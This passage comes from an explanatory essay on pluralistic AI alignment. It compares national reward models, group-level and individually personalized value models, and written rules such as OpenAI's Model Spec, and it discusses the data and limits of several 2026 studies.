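The Brazilian figures were not significantly better than chance. None of these figures show which replies people wanted, because the researchers asked which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in the evaluator's country, and someone can recognize a reply as typically Japanese and still dislike it. They also used the 36 prompts on which the models' cultural scores differed most, so the contrast would probably be weaker in ordinary use. Even so, the trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries.

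Oh and colleagues used real choices from PRISM participants and tried to isolate what was distinctive about each country. Their method runs every comparison through a general reward model and drops those where it already agrees with the annotator. The remaining comparisons get less weight the more strongly the general model disagrees:

weight = exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / b)

Here r is the general model's score and b sets how quickly the weight falls. If b is 1, a comparison where the general model scores the rejected reply half a point higher gets a weight of 0.61. If the gap is two points, the weight is 0.14.

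With the weaker of the two starting models, the best version of this method predicted 63.4% of choices, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training on the same country's data. When the researchers dropped the agreed comparisons without weighting the rest, accuracy fell to 46.9%, below chance. Annotators in these countries evidently share many preferences with annotators elsewhere, so a model trained only on the exceptions does badly. The method also matched national opinion surveys better than the general model did, averaging 89.7% compared with 83.0%. But this comparison covered only four countries, chosen because the method had done well there, and the match for Australia got slightly worse.

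Oh and colleagues chose these weights to avoid a skewed model, on the debatable assumption that strong disagreement with the general model probably reflects an error or an extreme view. But if a country really does reject something the general model scores highly, the method gives the least weight to the comparisons that show it. Repeating some questions would help distinguish firm local views from mistakes.

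Social groups within a country raise similar problems. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between white and Black raters was about as large. But training on every individual rating instead of the majority's rating changed toxicity scores by 0.084, more than twice the difference between men and women. Raters in the same group also disagreed a lot, with agreement on toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 across the six groups, where 1 is perfect.

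The main difficulty with group models is that they misdescribe many people within each group. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 70% of people in one and 30% in the other want a chatbot to tell young adults to follow their parents' wishes. Differences between the countries then account for 16% of the variance in answers, a higher share than for any of the six traits in the Global Preference Survey. A common model can satisfy half of all users, while separate national models can satisfy 70%. That is a substantial improvement, but each national model still misdescribes 30% of the people in its country. If the figures were 60% and 40%, which is more typical, each would misdescribe 40%.

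A model can match national averages and still make large errors about groups within a country. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a certain answer. A model that swaps the two figures gets both groups badly wrong but still matches the overall 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues recognize that a model built around a country's average risks stereotyping its people, but argue that ignoring national tendencies hides real differences. Every system also needs some default, and an Indian average is plausibly a more sensible one for Indian users than an American average on questions where the two countries clearly differ. In general, though, India as a whole is slightly closer to the United States in Muthukrishna and colleagues' figures than two Indian regions typically are to each other. National models are therefore easier to defend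 as a starting point that users can change than as a description of what users want.

### Models for individuals

If groups are too coarse, the developer can adapt the system to each person. Low-rank reward models do this by estimating a person's weights from their choices. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) gets the weights from a questionnaire instead. Both methods assume that people recognize the same values but rank them differently.

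Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values. Participants in a representative American sample answered 57 questions, which gave each person a score for every value relative to their own average. A language model rates each value's relevance to a user's request as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies these ratings by the user's scores and builds the reply around the two values with the highest products. For example, suppose a user who wants to put their savings into a friend's restaurant scores 1.2 on security, 0.8 on benevolence and −0.5 on self-direction. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The reply will emphasize security and concern for the friend, and play down the appeal of making one's own choices.

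The researchers tested several versions on 152 diverse profiles and on scenarios in which values conflict. They used a language model to rate which values each reply expressed, then measured how well the order of those values matched the user's ranking. A score of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Information about the user | Match with the user's ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
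| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 value scores | 0.29 |
| The values most relevant to the request | 0.37 |
| The same, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

Demographic information made almost no difference, which is further evidence against using groups as a substitute for individuals. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile. The match was worst for people who put power and achievement first, perhaps because the underlying model already leaned toward caution and concern for others. Such a system would therefore serve some people better than others, even though it treats every profile the same way.

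Human readers noticed a smaller effect. On a six-point scale, they rated the two chosen values only 0.19 points higher in replies from the version without extra training than in ordinary replies. A close match to someone's values also doesn't guarantee good advice. Someone who cares a great deal about security may know they are too cautious and want a reply that challenges them.

Personalization could also slow down changes in people's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled this mathematically. In their model, circumstances change and people gradually adjust their values to fit. Each person has an assistant that learns their values with some delay and pulls them back toward what it has learned. If α is the strength of this pull and λ is now the assistant's learning rate, and we leave out random changes and social influence,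 their equations imply that

lag with the assistant / lag without it = 1 + α/λ

The lag is how far a person's values trail behind steadily changing circumstances. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the person ends up three times as far behind. An assistant that learns quickly does much less harm, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend adaptive systems. They chose the strength of the pull instead of measuring it in real users, so the model only shows that such a trap is possible. It also assumes there is a best set of values for any circumstances, which many people would dispute.

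Even a perfect personal model can't settle questions where one policy has to apply to everyone. If a user asks for help secretly reading their partner's messages, the user's own values may favor helping, but the partner would be harmed and has no say in the conversation. A hospital that uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat first can't follow a different rule for each patient, since every patient might prefer a rule that puts them first. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate problem, because predicting what each user wants doesn't show how a system handles disagreement among users.

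Supporters of personalization can accept this and personalize only decisions whose consequences fall mainly on the user. This seems right for the warm and brisk replies, but someone still has to decide where to set the limit, and that can't be determined from any user's profile.

### Written limits and user choice

Developers can instead write down shared limits and let users decide the rest. This requires less agreement than pooling, because people only have to accept a short list of things a system must not do, or at least the procedure that produced the list, even if they rank replies differently.

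OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", is an example. Under its October 2026 revision, OpenAI's models should serve what people value, and should normally take users' instructions as the best evidence of what that is. They may do so only within limits the company has fixed. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, describes a warm, empathetic default style and ways to adapt it. The panicking user therefore gets the warm reply unless they ask for a brisk one, regardless of whether 70% or 40% of annotators prefer warmth.

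The obvious objection is that the company has replaced the preferences of thousands of annotators with its own. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that alignment is a problem of governance because we always have to ask for whom a system is aligned and what is sacrificed. Many people with a stake in a system neither build it nor use it. With predictive policing, for example, the communities the police watch most closely have the least opportunity to correct the model. LaCroix wants institutions that give affected people a way to contest a system's objectives, and a document that a company writes and revises by itself doesn't provide such a way.

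A defender of written rules can reply that pooling never removed the company's influence, since the company also chose the annotators, the candidate responses and the base model. Outsiders can at least read a written rule and object to it, but few could find the same rule in a reward model's scores.

A developer could also let the public decide, for example by asking a representative group of citizens to discuss possible limits and vote on them. Their majority votes could still contradict one another, but unlike annotators, the participants could hear one another's reasons and propose options missing from the list. Wu and Bodhwani consider collectively written principles a worthwhile goal for alignment, but caution that broad agreement doesn't necessarily preserve the full range of disagreement.

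Some of the hardest disagreements are about which limits should apply to all users. Agarwal and colleagues left their survey respondents' views as they were, so PLURAL includes replies that defend bribery or men's greater right to jobs. Their trained models came only slightly closer to national attitudes on gender equality, possibly because safety training had already pushed the models the other way. To match some countries better, a model would have to endorse unequal rights to work. Survey averages can't settle whether it should. A developer that forbids this sets limits that exclude people who hold the majority view in those countries, while one that allows it may expose women who use the system there to advice that treats them as having fewer rights.

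Written principles also need interpretation. To train a model on a rule such as "respect the user's choices", a developer needs people or another model to judge which of two replies follows it better, and annotators may read "respect" differently, as they did in the example of the parents' wishes. If the developer pools these judgments, the reward model will rank replies by how often annotators thought they followed the rule. A reply could then score highly because it fits the most common reading of "respect", even if the rule's writers meant something else.
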